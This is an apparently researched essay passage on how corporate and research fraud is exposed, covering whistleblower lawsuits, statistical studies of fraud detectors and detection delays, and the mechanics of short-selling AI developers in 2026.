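Brook Jackson, who held no short position, had first-hand evidence about how part of Pfizer's covid-19 vaccine trial was run. In September 2020 she worked for about two weeks as a regional director at Ventavia Research Group, a Texas company that ran three of the trial's sites. She said that Ventavia had falsified data, unblinded patients and been slow to follow up on side effects. She complained to her managers and then emailed the FDA. Ventavia fired her shortly afterwards, and the FDA did not follow up,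 according to a summary in The Wire Science.

*The BMJ*, a medical journal, published her allegations in Thacker's *Covid-19* (2021), an investigation based on internal documents, photographs and recordings she had supplied. Thacker reported that the FDA had inspected nine of the trial's 153 sites, none of them Ventavia's. Pfizer later hired Ventavia for four more trials.

Even if everything Jackson said was true, the trial's main result would not have changed much. According to Thacker, the company enrolled about 1,000 of the roughly 44,000 participants. The result was based on 170 cases of covid-19, 162 in the placebo group and 8 in the vaccine group. The groups were about the same size, so the vaccine's efficacy was about 1 − 8/162 = 95%.

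If Ventavia had missed ten cases among its vaccinated participants and none among the others, the efficacy would have been 1 − 18/162 = 89%. For efficacy to fall to 50%, the FDA's minimum, Ventavia would have had to miss 73 cases among about 500 vaccinated people. That is implausible, because fewer than 1% of the placebo group fell ill in the whole trial. The calculation does not give the same reassurance about side effects, because a careless site could easily miss a rare one.

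Thacker's article did little to help readers make this distinction, and vaccine opponents used it widely. Science-Based Medicine, a website that criticises medical misinformation, attacked the article and its author. But a bad site can matter a lot in other trials. Stanford law professor Hank Greely notes in Science's *Alzheimer’s drug developers accuse clinical trial sites of faking data* (2026) that false data from a few participants can skew the result when a drug shows only borderline effectiveness.

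Jackson filed a qui tam suit in January 2021. She argued that the false data had led the FDA to authorise the vaccine, and therefore the government to spend billions of dollars on it. To win, a whistleblower must show that the falsehood was material to the government's decision to pay. The Supreme Court held in *Universal Health Services v. Escobar* (2016) that the government paying in full despite knowing of a violation is very strong evidence that the violation was not material.

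Jackson had told the FDA about Ventavia before the agency authorised the vaccine, and the government kept buying doses after she sued. The trial court dismissed her complaint in March 2023, largely for this reason. She filed a revised version, and drbowden's *Whistleblower Protections and Government Intervention* recounts that the government then intervened to have the suit dismissed, which the court allowed. She appealed in September 2024, and the appeals court has heard arguments. No court has held a trial on whether her account of Ventavia was accurate.

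Warning the authorities early can weaken a whistleblower's later lawsuit. If officials know about the problem and keep paying, whatever their reasons, the defendant can cite their decision as proof that the problem did not matter. A government that has bought and promoted a product may also be reluctant to help a whistleblower prove that it relied on false data.

Ranbaxy might have tried a similar argument, since the FDA kept approving its drugs for years after Thakur's first email. But Thakur sued before the *Escobar* ruling and had the Justice Department's support, and Ranbaxy settled before a court could decide. Qui tam suits may also become unavailable. A district court has declared them unconstitutional, and Steptoe thought the Supreme Court might take up the question as early as late 2026.

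### Records, inspectors and public results

Drug makers have to keep complete laboratory data on each batch for at least a year after it expires. This rule helped inspectors catch Ranbaxy because they could treat discarded data as a violation in itself, without first working out what the data would have shown. The records Ranbaxy kept often contradicted each other, because somebody who invents a test date also has to make the logbooks, storage records and staff attendance agree with it. When the company audited the stability data in 15 approved applications, it found 1,676 errors.

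Lying to the FDA about a test is also a crime, whatever the quality of the medicine. Four of Ranbaxy's seven felonies were false statements to the agency, so prosecutors could win convictions without showing that the drugs had harmed anybody. The battery start-up has no comparable duty to send a regulator its cycle tests or keep them for an inspector. Academic laboratories fall in between. Wang's failure to produce his notebooks damaged his reputation, but it also left CUNY unable to prove its case.

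FDA inspectors can enter a drug factory and read its records, but they are much more effective when an insider tells them where to look. When they visited Paonta Sahib in December 2004, shortly after Kumar had told the directors about the fabricated data, they found nothing wrong. Fourteen months later, with Thakur's information, they found the refrigerators. Government auditors cited by Eban reported that regulators inspected only 11% of foreign drug plants in 2009, compared with 40% of domestic ones. Gary Buehler, who ran the FDA's generic drugs office for ten years, admitted that the approval system depends on applicants being honest.

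Because the government buys so many medicines, employees in this industry are also more likely than most to be able to bring a qui tam suit. Dyck, Morse and Zingales found that employees exposed a larger share of frauds in health care than in other industries. The possible reward depends on how much the government has spent. Cassava had no drug on the market, so the main public money involved was Wang's research grants.

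Companies normally have to run large trials before they can sell a new drug, a test few other technologies face, and investors soon learn whether the trials succeeded. Simufilam's trial settled the question that image analysts, journals and a university could not, though only four years after the September 2020 announcement. Makers of generic drugs don't run trials of this kind, so Ranbaxy could have gone on selling untested medicines without a public trial result ever contradicting its data.

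## Statistical studies of who exposes corporate fraud and how much stays hidden

Case histories such as those of Nikola, Theranos and Ranbaxy show how false claims are exposed, but not how often, because they leave out the claims that nobody catches. Several groups of economists have tried to fill this gap by collecting every alleged fraud that meets fixed criteria and recording who exposed each one.

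### Who exposed 216 alleged frauds

The fullest count is *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?*, published in 2010. Dyck, Morse and Zingales began with 2,171 securities class actions from 1996 to 2004. Law firms sue after almost any sharp fall in a share price, so the list should include nearly every large fraud that came out at a listed company, along with many weak suits. To remove the weak ones, the economists:

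1. kept only US companies with at least $750 million in assets, which left 501 suits;
2. dropped suits that judges dismissed, suits that settled for less than $3 million, and suits over misconduct by outsiders such as banks, which left 230;
3. dropped 14 suits over optimistic statements that the company could not have known were wrong at the time, which left 216.

Almost all of the companies that settled did so without admitting wrongdoing, so these are alleged frauds.

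The researchers read about 800 news articles per case to identify the detector. A law student and at least one of the economists classified each case independently, and the economists classified them all again a year later. They looked for whoever started the exposure, who was not always the person the press later celebrated. For the energy company Enron, they credited the Texas edition of The Wall Street Journal, not Sherron Watkins, the employee known as the Enron whistleblower. Share prices fell by an average of 20% in the two days around the exposures they identified, so they had probably found the right moment in most cases.

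Companies themselves revealed 64 of the 216 frauds, usually after a change of management or a financial crisis. Outsiders and employees exposed the other 152:

| Who exposed the fraud | Cases before adjusting for hidden short sellers | Cases after adjusting | Share after adjusting | Share weighted by penalties |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Employees | 26 | 26 | 17.1% | 16.8% |
| Short sellers | 5 | 22 | 14.5% | 13.9% |
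| Financial analysts | 24 | 21 | 13.8% | 15.9% |
| Industry regulators and other agencies | 20 | 20 | 13.2% | 9.3% |
| Media | 22 | 20 | 13.2% | 23.5% |
| Auditors | 16 | 16 | 10.5% | 7.4% |
| SEC | 10 | 10 | 6.6% | 5.7% |
| Clients and competitors | 9 | 7 | 4.6% | 1.8% |
| Shareholders | 5 | 5 | 3.3% | 3.5% |
| Law firms | 5 | 5 | 3.3% | 2.3% |
| Total | 142 | 152 | 100% | 100% |

The last column gives more weight to cases that ended in larger fines and settlements, with a cap so that a few very large cases like Enron don't dominate the results.

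Auditors, the SEC and industry regulators exposed 46 of the 152 cases, or 30%. Their share was larger in the 2007 draft that the NBER circulated, and the employees' share was slightly larger too, at 19%. Auditors had a good reason to keep quiet, because half of those who exposed a client's fraud lost the client within about a year, compared with about 15% of auditors whose client's fraud came out some other way.

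The rule of one detector per case matters most for employees and reporters. Dyck, Morse and Zingales credited the media only if the article did not attribute its information to anyone else, even an anonymous employee. By that rule, Carreyrou's first article on Theranos would count as an exposure by employees, but the same investigation would have counted for the press if he had not mentioned his sources. The economists acknowledge that they could not detect secret tips, so employees probably helped expose more than 17% of the cases.

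### Five short sellers or 22?

News coverage identified a short seller as the detector in only five of the 142 cases (3.5%). But short sellers often prefer to stay anonymous, because a company can sue them or cut off their access to information. The economists therefore reassigned a case to a short seller if the company's average short interest over the three months before exposure was more than three standard deviations above its level in the previous year.

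This added 17 cases. The company itself had revealed ten of them, analysts three, the media two, and clients or competitors two. One was 3Com, a maker of computer networking equipment that was taking over U.S. Robotics. Herb Greenberg, a columnist at the San Francisco Chronicle, noticed in a company filing that U.S. Robotics' revenue had dropped from around $200 million a month to about $7 million just before the merger. The economists first credited the newspaper, then credited short sellers instead because short interest had been unusually high.

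A jump in short interest shows that some traders expected bad news, but not that they exposed it. Some of them may have read the same filing as Greenberg. Dyck, Morse and Zingales consider the adjusted figures more credible, but they call this way of assigning cases generous. Among the 112 cases with the firmest evidence of who detected the fraud, short sellers account for 9.8%. Short sellers plausibly exposed between 3.5% and 14.5% of the cases. Secondhand accounts often give only the top of that range. For example, WNN's *University of Chicago researcher finds whistleblowers are best detectors of fraud* (2010) puts short sellers second with 14.5% and doesn't mention the adjustment.

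The sample also ends in 2004, before the activist campaigns that Molk and Partnoy studied. Activists like Anderson may well expose a larger share of frauds today.

### What reporters find for themselves

The media's share rises from 13% to almost 24% when cases are weighted by the size of the penalty. The typical company exposed by the press had $11.4 billion in assets, compared with $4.3 billion for companies exposed by all external detectors, and the typical penalty was more than four times as large. Ten of the 11 exposures in daily newspapers appeared in The Wall Street Journal or The New York Times. Small trade publications exposed four more companies, including the drug maker Bristol Myers Squibb, which was exposed by The Cancer Letter. Trade reporters have fewer readers but know a technical field well, which should help them assess research claims.

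Exposing a fraud seems to protect a reporter's career more than it advances it. The economists compared 17 journalists who had exposed a fraud with 154 colleagues in similar jobs. Three years later, 24% of the first group had been promoted, compared with 22% of their colleagues. But only 6% of the first group had moved to a lesser job, compared with 26% of their colleagues.

Miller's *The Press as a Watchdog for Accounting Fraud* (2006) studied 263 accounting frauds that the SEC took action on between 1987 and 2002. In 75 of them (29%), the press alleged fraud before the company or the SEC had announced anything, according to the Columbia Journalism Review. This looks like a more favorable result for the press, but the count includes articles that only repeated what analysts, auditors or lawsuits had already alleged. Miller found that those articles gave investors no new information, while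 articles with original analysis did.

Investigations like Carreyrou's were much rarer. Roush (2007), in *Nice odds if you can get them*, quotes CJR as saying that reporters relied largely on non-public sources in "just over 10 percent of all cases". That is about 27 cases in 16 years if it refers to all 263 frauds, or about eight if it refers to the 75 that the press alleged first.

Most of the companies that the SEC takes action against are small. Their median market value was $262 million, compared with $3.5 billion in Dyck, Morse and Zingales's sample of 216, according to their *Internet Appendix* (2010). The company was the source of the information in 71% of Miller's cases, but in only 32% of theirs. Outsiders may pay little attention to small companies, or the news coverage may be too thin to show who forced the company to confess. In either case, the percentages in the table are a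 poor guide to who would expose a small technology company.

### How much fraud nobody catches

The share of exposed frauds that each group uncovered does not show how many frauds stayed hidden. *How pervasive is corporate fraud?* (Dyck, Morse and Zingales, 2023) estimates that number from what happened to clients of the accounting firm Arthur Andersen, which in 2001 audited about a fifth of large listed US companies, including Enron. After Enron's fraud came out that autumn, Andersen collapsed and its clients had to find new auditors. The new auditors had strong reasons to search the old accounts for problems, while reporters and short sellers looked for other frauds like Enron's.

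The economists compared 353 former Andersen clients with 2,404 other large companies. They counted only frauds that had begun before December 2001 and came to light by the end of 2003. Since nobody had expected Andersen to collapse, its clients could not have cleaned up in advance. The calculation goes like this:

1. In any group, the share of companies that get caught equals the share that commit fraud multiplied by the chance of detection.
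2. Assume that Andersen's clients committed fraud as often as other companies.
3. Assume that the extra scrutiny exposed every fraud among the former Andersen clients, so that their chance of detection was 100%.
4. The normal chance of detection is then the share caught among other companies divided by the share caught among former Andersen clients.

For example, if 3% of the former Andersen clients and 1% of the other companies had been caught, the normal chance of detection would be one in three.

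The real answer depends on what counts as fraud:

| Type of misconduct | Cases | Estimated chance of detection |
|---|---|---|
| Securities fraud that an auditor helped reveal | 21 | 29% |
| Accounting restatements, excluding clerical errors | 168 | 34% |
| Securities class actions | 63 | 47% |
| SEC accounting enforcement | 59 | 52% |

The economists prefer a combined estimate from the first two rows, because a new auditor is most likely to find those problems. They estimate that 33% of frauds come to light in normal times, with a 95% confidence interval of 24% to 45%, so about two thirds stay hidden.

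In an average year, about 3.4% of large companies were committing a securities fraud that somebody later exposed. An estimate that 33% of frauds are exposed suggests that about 10% of large companies were committing one. Using the estimate for class actions, 47%, gives 7%.

The first assumption, that Andersen's clients were no more dishonest than other companies, has reasonable support. They did no worse on eight measures of fraud or suspicious accounting from 1998 to 2000. From 2004 to 2006, after the special scrutiny had faded, the two groups showed no statistically significant difference, although the estimate for class actions was imprecise. The evidence is weaker for the 21 frauds that auditors helped reveal. Leaving out communications and transport companies, which were overrepresented among Andersen's clients, raises the estimated chance of detecting this type of fraud from 29% to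 59%. The estimate for restatements hardly changes, so it is more trustworthy.

The second assumption is almost certainly wrong, since even a very suspicious auditor misses things, and the error makes the estimated chance of detection too high. If the extra scrutiny exposed only 80% of the frauds at former Andersen clients, the normal chance of detection would be 0.8 × 33%, or about 26%. The economists therefore describe their figure as an upper limit.

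The estimate could also be too pessimistic. A nervous new auditor may have insisted on restatements that a calmer one would not have required, and each of these would make normal detection look worse than it is. The estimate has also changed since an earlier draft, *How Pervasive Is Corporate Fraud?*, in which Dyck, Morse and Zingales (2014) concluded that only a quarter of frauds were detected and that one large company in seven was committing fraud. Other researchers' methods produce an even wider range. One model of accounting manipulation cited in the 2023 article puts the chance of detection at 6%.

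Employees exposed 26 of the 216 known frauds, or 12%. If only a third of frauds become known, employees exposed about 4% of all frauds, and short sellers exposed between 1% and 3%. These figures are rough because the one-third estimate and the count of detectors come from studies that define fraud differently, but they suggest that any one kind of detector was unlikely to expose a company committing fraud.

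### Do rewards bring employees forward?

Employees can often bring qui tam suits in health care, where the government pays many of the bills, but seldom in most other industries. In their sample of 216 cases, Dyck, Morse and Zingales found that employees exposed 41% of the health care frauds revealed by external detectors, but only 14% of those in other industries. The difference is statistically significant, although the percentages imply that the health care figure is based on only about 17 cases, of which employees exposed about seven.

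Health care also differs from other industries in ways unrelated to rewards. Employees may speak up because a fraud could hurt patients, or because working under strict regulation has made them take rules seriously. The economists found no evidence that employees were more likely to expose fraud in regulated industries generally. Health care companies may also have fewer layers of management, which would let more employees see what executives are doing, but the gap between health care and other industries remained about as large after the economists accounted for this. The prospect of a reward did not seem to attract baseless claims, since weak suits made up a smaller share of cases in health care than elsewhere.

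This is fairly good evidence that money matters to whistleblowers, although nobody assigned rewards to industries at random. The size of the rewards is consistent with it. In the three qui tam cases in the sample that had paid out by the time of the study, the whistleblowers received $35 million, $35 million and $70 million.

Employees without access to such a reward had few ways to profit from exposing fraud. Ted Beatty, a management trainee at the energy company Dynegy, began to short its shares but stopped when he realised he was breaking insider trading rules. He then gave information to a short seller, who didn't pay him, and to a newspaper, which refused to. A law firm gave him a small consulting contract. He couldn't find another job and had to leave his home town. Lackey's $600,000 from Hindenburg was much more than most insiders could have expected.

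Legal protection seems to have done less than money to get employees to expose fraud. The Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 made it illegal for listed companies to retaliate against employees who report fraud, but employees' share of exposures fell from 18% before the law to 13% after it. This doesn't prove that the protection was useless, because auditors' share rose from 6% to 24% over the same period, which would lower the combined share of the other groups even if they exposed as many frauds as before. The SEC's current whistleblower awards date from 2010, after all of these cases, so the cases can't show whether the awards work.

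### The short-selling experiment

Between 2005 and 2007, the SEC ran an experiment in which it exempted a third of the companies in the Russell 3000, an index of large US listed companies, from "price tests", rules that restricted short selling while a share's price was falling. Because the SEC chose the companies arbitrarily, any later difference between the two groups should be due to the exemption.

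In *Short Selling and Earnings Management*, Fang, Huang and Karpoff (2016) used the experiment to test whether short sellers curb misreporting. The exempted companies made less use of discretionary accruals, accounting entries that depend on managers' judgement and can shift profits between periods. They also became less likely to beat their earnings targets by a suspiciously small margin. Both measures returned to their old levels when the programme ended. Exempted companies were also more likely to be caught for frauds they had started before the programme began, which suggests that easier short selling helps to expose existing frauds as well as discourage new ones.

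*Reusing Natural Experiments* (Heath, Ringgenberg and colleagues, 2022) reports that researchers have used the same SEC experiment to examine more than 400 variables. Economists usually call a result statistically significant if chance alone would produce one that strong less than 5% of the time. Testing 400 outcomes that the exemption did not affect would therefore still produce about 20 significant results on average. The paper's simulation of a similar situation, with 293 variables and only ten real effects, produced about 25 false discoveries as well as the ten true ones. Many of the published results from the SEC's experiment did not meet the stricter standard that the paper applied.

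*The Road to False Positives* (2024) notes that early studies of the experiment found that lifting the restrictions had no effect on short interest, share returns, volatility or how efficiently prices reflected information. If the exemption didn't change short selling, it is hard to see how it could have affected companies indirectly, yet more than 80 studies report that it did. The paper re-examines the main results of ten of these studies with a simple, standard method and finds that none of them holds up.

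The threat of short selling might have made managers more careful with their accounts, even if the amount of short selling stayed the same. It explains less convincingly why more old frauds came out, since somebody still had to find them. The finding by Fang and colleagues may be right, but it is weak evidence that short sellers expose fraud. The case histories and the share price studies are better evidence, even though neither is randomised.

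### When a newspaper closes

The best evidence on reporters as detectors of corporate misconduct comes from local newspaper closures. Heese, Pérez-Cavazos and Peter (2021), in *When the Local Newspaper Leaves Town*, studied 26,450 violations of federal rules at 10,647 facilities belonging to listed companies, from 2000 to 2017. The violations ranged from pollution and unsafe workplaces to securities fraud. In the three years after a local newspaper closed, violations at nearby facilities rose by 1.1% and penalties by 15.2%.

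Heese and colleagues conclude that local economic conditions do not explain the increase in violations, although newspapers often close in struggling towns, where a factory might break rules anyway. Federal agencies recorded these violations and would probably receive fewer leads with fewer reporters around, so the increase most likely means that companies behaved worse. A newspaper can therefore prevent misconduct that it would never have written about, and a count of exposures like the one in the table does not include this effect.

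Business reporters may have a similar effect on company accounts. After the Wall Street Journal closed its Boston bureau in 2009, local companies became more likely to misstate their finances, according to *The Effect of Newspaper Entry and Exit on Firm Behavior*. The increase came from serious misstatements, not minor errors. This result depends on a single closure during a financial crisis, so it deserves less weight than the study of local newspapers.

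### How far the results apply to research claims

Few of the frauds in these studies concern research. More than half of the 216 cases involved a correction of the company's accounts or a similar accounting problem. The remaining 43% were mostly failures to disclose bad news or misleading statements about the future. The pharmacy chain CVS, for example, allegedly promoted its expansion plans without mentioning that it could not find enough pharmacists.

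At least one case does involve a technology that was not ready. Almost immediately after a competitor announced a 56K modem, a faster device for connecting to the internet by telephone, Ascend Communications said it would ship one first. There were strong signs at the time that this was impossible, including some from the supplier that was supposed to make the modem. Greenberg, the columnist who had also examined 3Com's filing, exposed the claim.

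The cases without an accounting correction are a better guide to research claims than the full sample, because the detector had to notice something other than a wrong number in the accounts. The *Internet Appendix* gives the percentage of each detector's cases that involved a correction, which makes it possible to work out roughly who exposed the other 62:

| Who exposed the fraud | Cases without an accounting correction |
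|---|---|
| Financial analysts | 12 |
| Short sellers (after adjusting) | 12 |
| Employees | 10 |
| Industry regulators and other agencies | 9 |
| Media | 8 |
| Law firms | 4 |
| Shareholders | 3 |
| Auditors | 2 |
| Clients and competitors | 2 |
| SEC | 0 |

Auditors and the SEC exposed 26 of the 152 cases overall, but only two of these. This is consistent with auditors checking little besides the accounts, and it suggests that they would seldom catch a false research claim. Industry regulators did much better, but most oversee one kind of business, such as airlines or drug makers. In an industry without such a regulator, the main threats to a company making false claims would be analysts, short sellers, employees and reporters. The numbers are small, though, and the figure for short sellers depends on the generous adjustment.

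The one-third estimate is even harder to apply to research, because it is based on how much more fraud came out when new auditors checked companies' books, and those auditors did not inspect laboratories. To estimate the same rate for research claims, economists would need an event that sent new investigators into hundreds of companies' laboratories at once.

The samples also leave out most of the companies that make ambitious research claims. Theranos was private, Ranbaxy was Indian, and Cassava was probably too small, so of the main cases described so far, only Nikola could have qualified for the sample of 216. Fraud at smaller listed companies may also be detected less often. When the 2023 study repeated the Andersen comparison for companies with less than $750 million in assets, the estimated chance of detection for securities class actions fell from 47% to 29%. Part of the reason is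 that lawyers have less to gain from suing a company with little money.

The closest equivalent for private companies is the start-up study *Venture Fraud*, but it also had to find its cases through lawsuits, official charges and press reports. If a start-up exaggerated its results, ran out of money and closed before anyone complained, its investors probably blamed bad luck, and no researcher has counted the case.

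## How long exposure takes

Even frauds that come to light have often run for years. Published estimates of the delay vary widely because they measure different things, such as how long an employee steals before the employer notices or how early short sellers start betting against a company. None measures how long overstated research claims go undetected, so the best evidence on that comes from dating individual cases.

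### What the published figures measure

The Association of Certified Fraud Examiners (ACFE), a professional body for fraud investigators, surveys its members every two years about cases they have worked on. ACFE's *Occupational Fraud 2026* (2026) covers 2,402 cases that members investigated between January 2024 and September 2025. The median fraud lasted 12 months before detection. A third were detected within six months, and 5% lasted more than five years. The median was 18 months in the 2016 edition and has been 12 since 2022.

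Most of these cases are unlike overstated research. In 90% of them an employee stole or misused the employer's property, so the employer was the victim and wanted to find the culprit. When a chief executive exaggerates a battery's cycle life, the company gains from the lie, at least for a while. The figures for false financial statements and for senior staff are more relevant. Frauds involving false financial statements lasted a median of 24 months, and frauds by owners and executives lasted 23, compared with 8 for those by ordinary employees. Two years is therefore a better first guess than one for how long an overstated research claim goes unexposed.

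Tips uncovered 43% of the frauds, nearly three times as many as any other method. Employees supplied 55% of the tips and customers 21%. The frauds that tips uncovered had also lasted a median of 12 months. Surveillance and monitoring caught frauds after six months, probably in part because they tend to catch simple thefts.

Karpoff and Lou (2010) found in *Short Sellers and Financial Misconduct* that when listed companies misrepresented their finances, short interest above the normal level rose steadily over the 19 months before the public found out, and rose more when the misconduct was severe. That period starts when short selling picks up, not when the company first lies, so it doesn't measure how long detection took. It is also an average across companies, so it doesn't show that a typical short seller waited 19 months. But it suggests that some traders suspect a fraud a year or more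 before most investors know about it.

Karpoff and Lou found that frauds tended to be discovered sooner when short selling was heavier. Short sellers may speed up exposure, or they may pick companies whose frauds would soon have come out anyway.

Whistleblowers can affect how long government enforcement takes. *Whistleblowers and Outcomes of Financial Misrepresentation Enforcement Actions* (Call, Martin and colleagues, 2018) compared US cases brought since 2002 and found that regulators began proceedings sooner in those with an employee whistleblower than in those without. An earlier version, *The Impact of Whistleblowers on Financial Misrepresentation Enforcement Actions* (Call, Martin and colleagues, 2015), used 1,133 cases going back to 1978 and seems to point the other way. It found that whistleblowers lengthened enforcement by about 10 months, or 10.9%, which implies that a case without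 one took about 92 months.

Both findings could be right. An employee's documents may lead an agency to open a case and then give it much more to investigate. The earlier version also found that whistleblowers' cases ended in larger fines and longer prison sentences, which fits this explanation. But the two versions cover different periods, so one effect can't simply be subtracted from the other. Both also leave out tips that never led to an enforcement case. Even a correct tip can fail to produce a case for years. One man tried over nine years to alert the SEC to Bernie Madoff's Ponzi scheme, in which Madoff paid existing investors with new investors' money.

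### The dates in four cases

The table gives the five dates for Nikola, Theranos, Ranbaxy and Cassava. The final outcome is the verdict, plea or settlement that decided the main case, not counting appeals or Milton's later pardon.

| | Nikola | Theranos | Ranbaxy | Cassava |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First false claim | December 2016 | Late 2006 | 2003 or earlier | September 2020 |
| First internal objection | None known | Late 2006 | 2003 | None known |
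| Exposure | June 2020 | October 2015 | July 2008 | September 2024 |
| First official action | By November 2020 | 2012 | October 2005 | By June 2024 |
| Final outcome | October 2022 | January 2022 | May 2013 | September 2024 |
| **Detection lag** | 42 months | About 107 months | At least 55 months | 48 months |
| **Internal objection to exposure** | Unknown | About 107 months | At least 55 months | Unknown |
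| **Official action compared with exposure** | Up to 5 months later | At least 34 months earlier | 33 months earlier | At least 3 months earlier |
| **Exposure to final outcome** | 28 months | 75 months | 58 months | 0 months |

Two of the columns depend on debatable choices. Ranbaxy's dates start in 2003, when consultants found faults in its stability testing, because nobody has established when it first sent false data to a regulator. For Cassava, the claim is the September 2020 announcement of its trial results, and the exposure is the SEC's evidence, which was the first specific evidence published against that claim. The short sellers' petition came 11 months after the announcement, but it relied on images from other research. If the petition counts as the exposure, the final outcome came 37 months later.

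For most of the detection lag, people inside these companies had evidence that the public did not. Nikola's engineers knew on the night of the unveiling that the truck had no motors. Theranos's chief financial officer objected to the faked demonstrations in 2006, though that objection is not evidence about the blood tests the company sold years later. Tyler Shultz had evidence about those tests when he complained to Holmes in April 2014, 18 months before the Journal's article.

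Publication was much quicker once someone with a reason to publish had found a source. Business Insider dates Carreyrou's first contact with the former laboratory director to February 26, 2015, about seven and a half months before his article. Hindenburg took about three months at most. In both cases, this stage was only about 7% of the time between the first false claim and publication. Theranos still won its first FDA approval during this stage, in July 2015.

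In three of the four cases, an authority had taken some step before the public saw specific evidence, but the early steps against Theranos and Ranbaxy did not warn investors or patients. After exposure, agencies that can inspect a company tend to move faster than prosecutors. CMS sent Theranos its warning about patient safety on January 25, 2016, according to Refinery29 (2019), just over three months after the Journal's article. The SEC's charges came 29 months after the article, and Holmes's conviction came after 75 months. Prosecutors moved faster in the Nikola case, charging Milton 13 months after Bloomberg's story. A jury convicted him 15 months later.

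An investor needs the evidence more than the verdict, because she can sell her shares as soon as the evidence convinces her. But other investors may take a long time to be persuaded. In *Go Down Fighting*, Lamont studied 266 companies that threatened short sellers, took action against them or accused them of lying or breaking the law. Over the next year, these companies' shares trailed the market by about 2% a month. Had investors believed the short sellers immediately, most of that underperformance should have come at once. Fraser Perring, whose firm Viceroy Research bet against Wirecard, told Warner that the fight lasted four and a half years and that at one point he was "negative millions".

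### Why the true delays are longer

Legal documents often date a fraud from later than it began. Prosecutors choose a period they can prove and that fits the charges, which may leave out the earliest lies. Milton's indictment dates his scheme from "at least in or about November 2019" (U.S. Attorney's Office, Southern District of New York, *Former Nikola Corporation CEO Trevor Milton Charged In Securities Fraud Scheme*). A researcher who used that date would record a detection lag of seven months instead of 42. RAPS (2018) reports that the SEC's complaint against Holmes covers what she told investors from late 2013. Using that date would cut the Theranos lag to about two years.

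A study can also end too early. Suppose that many companies make false claims on the same day, and that each claim has the same chance of exposure every month, however long it has already survived. Exposure times then follow what statisticians call an exponential distribution. If the true average is 60 months and a researcher looks back after 36:

1. The share of claims exposed so far is 1 − e^(−36/60), or about 45%.
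2. The average delay among those claims is 60 − 36 × 0.549 ÷ 0.451, or about 16 months. (The 0.549 is the share still hidden and the 0.451 is the share exposed.)

The researcher would report an average of 16 months when the true average is 60. Her estimate would improve only slowly if she waited longer. After ten years, she would see 86% of the cases, and their average delay would be 41 months.

The average delay observed in the 36-month study would also barely differ between a slow process and a very slow one. If the true average were 120 months, she would see 26% of the cases, and their average delay would be about 17 months, only one month longer than if the true average were 60 months. She could tell the two apart if she knew how many false claims there were to begin with, because she would see 45% of them with the shorter average and 26% with the longer one, but nobody knows that number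 for fraud. Any early average for overstated AI results will have the same problem, since so many of the claims are recent.

The ACFE's survey mostly avoids this error because it selects frauds by when members investigated them, so it can include a fraud that began ten years earlier. But Dyck, Morse and Zingales estimate that about two thirds of frauds at large listed companies stay hidden. If they are right, most of these frauds have no detection lag to measure.

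### What shortens or lengthens the delay

A stock market listing probably shortens the delay before exposure. Karpoff and Lou's finding on faster discovery supports this, although their data cover false accounts and only companies whose shares investors could already short. Nikola is more direct evidence, because it was exposed 13 days after its shares began trading under its own name. Cassava is a counterexample, because it was listed throughout and the SEC's evidence still took four years to appear.

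Exposure can come sooner when customers are able to test the product. Theranos went unexposed for about seven years before it sold tests to the public, but was exposed about two years after it started selling them. In August 2016 Muddy Waters took a short position in St. Jude Medical and, relying on work by the security firm MedSec, alleged that hackers could attack some of its pacemakers and defibrillators. According to Warner, federal agencies confirmed the weakness within a few months. That dispute was over a safety flaw, not overstated research, but it shows how quickly people can settle a technical question when they can get hold of the product. Ranbaxy's customers had its pills too, but a patient can't tell whether a company tested a pill's shelf life. These are only three cases, and although the ACFE's figure for customers' tips is based on far more, most of its cases involve theft.

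A promise with a date should also speed up exposure. If the battery start-up says it will deliver 1,000-cycle cells to a carmaker by June, a reporter can ask the carmaker in July whether they arrived. She might have to wait years to check a promise to deliver them "within the decade". This inference is plausible given how the detectors work, but the four cases are too few and too different to test it.

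The data on internal reporting channels are better. In the ACFE's survey, frauds lasted a median of 11 months at organisations with a formal way to report them, such as a hotline, and 17 months at those without one. Organisations with hotlines may also have better controls of other kinds, so the hotline may not account for the full six-month difference. A hotline is also likely to help less when the person making the false claim runs the company, as Shultz found at Theranos.

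Secrecy agreements and legal threats probably delay exposure, but the evidence comes from a few cases. Theranos and Nikola both used them against former staff, and both companies' secrets came out anyway. If threats kept an employee from ever talking to a reporter, there would be no public case to study.

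## Betting against an AI developer, listed or private

Going public seems to have drawn short sellers to Nikola. If it does the same for AI developers, two of the leading ones became more likely targets in 2026. SpaceX, which owns xAI, went public in mid-June. Anthropic began trading on November 19 after raising $81.3 billion at $83 a share, the largest initial public offering in history, according to Euronews' *Anthropic shares open 34% above IPO price in Nasdaq debut* (2026).

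OpenAI submitted a confidential draft of its registration statement in June but did not commit to a date, explaining in a statement that some of its plans were "likely easier as a private company" (CBS News, *OpenAI says it filed confidential IPO*). Its president, Greg Brockman, said in November that the company should be ready to list in 2027 (Kitson, *OpenAI expects to be ready for an IPO in 2027*, 2026).

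| Developer | Status in December 2026 | Can an investor short it? |
|---|---|---|
| Google DeepMind | Part of Alphabet, listed | Yes, through Alphabet |
| Meta, Microsoft | Listed | Yes |
| xAI | Part of SpaceX, listed since June 2026 | Yes, through SpaceX |
| Anthropic | Listed since November 19, 2026 | Yes |
| Alibaba, Baidu, Tencent | Listed in Hong Kong | Yes |
| Zhipu, MiniMax | Listed in Hong Kong since January 2026 | Only if the exchange has approved the shares for short selling |
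| OpenAI | Private, with a confidential draft filed | No |
| Safe Superintelligence, Thinking Machines Lab, Mistral, DeepSeek | Private at the start of 2026, with no listing known since | No |

Alphabet, Meta and Microsoft earn most of their money from advertising, software and cloud services, so a false claim about one AI model might barely affect their share prices. SpaceX is a more direct bet on AI, which brought in $2.56 billion of its $7.81 billion in second-quarter revenue. Anthropic would be more direct still, because it sells little besides AI.

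Only a small fraction of Anthropic's shares is available to borrow. At $83 a share, $81.3 billion corresponds to about 980 million shares, while the $2 trillion valuation implied by the opening price of $111.50 corresponds to about 18 billion. Most of the other shares belong to people who have agreed not to sell for a set period after the listing, known as a lock-up.

### Why nobody can short OpenAI's shares

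To short OpenAI, an investor would have to find a shareholder willing to lend. Brokers and funds routinely lend listed shares, but no comparable market exists for OpenAI's shares, which belong largely to employees, venture funds and big companies. Shareholders in private companies also usually need the company's consent to sell, and OpenAI has warned that it won't recognise sales made without it. The company could therefore block a short seller from selling the borrowed shares and from buying replacements.

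A short seller and her lender would also struggle to agree on collateral without a continuous market price. OpenAI was worth $852 billion in June, and by November it was discussing a funding round that could value it at more than $1.4 trillion. A short seller who had managed to sell at the first price would have been down 64% at the second, with little chance to cut her losses in between.

### Shorting OpenAI's partners

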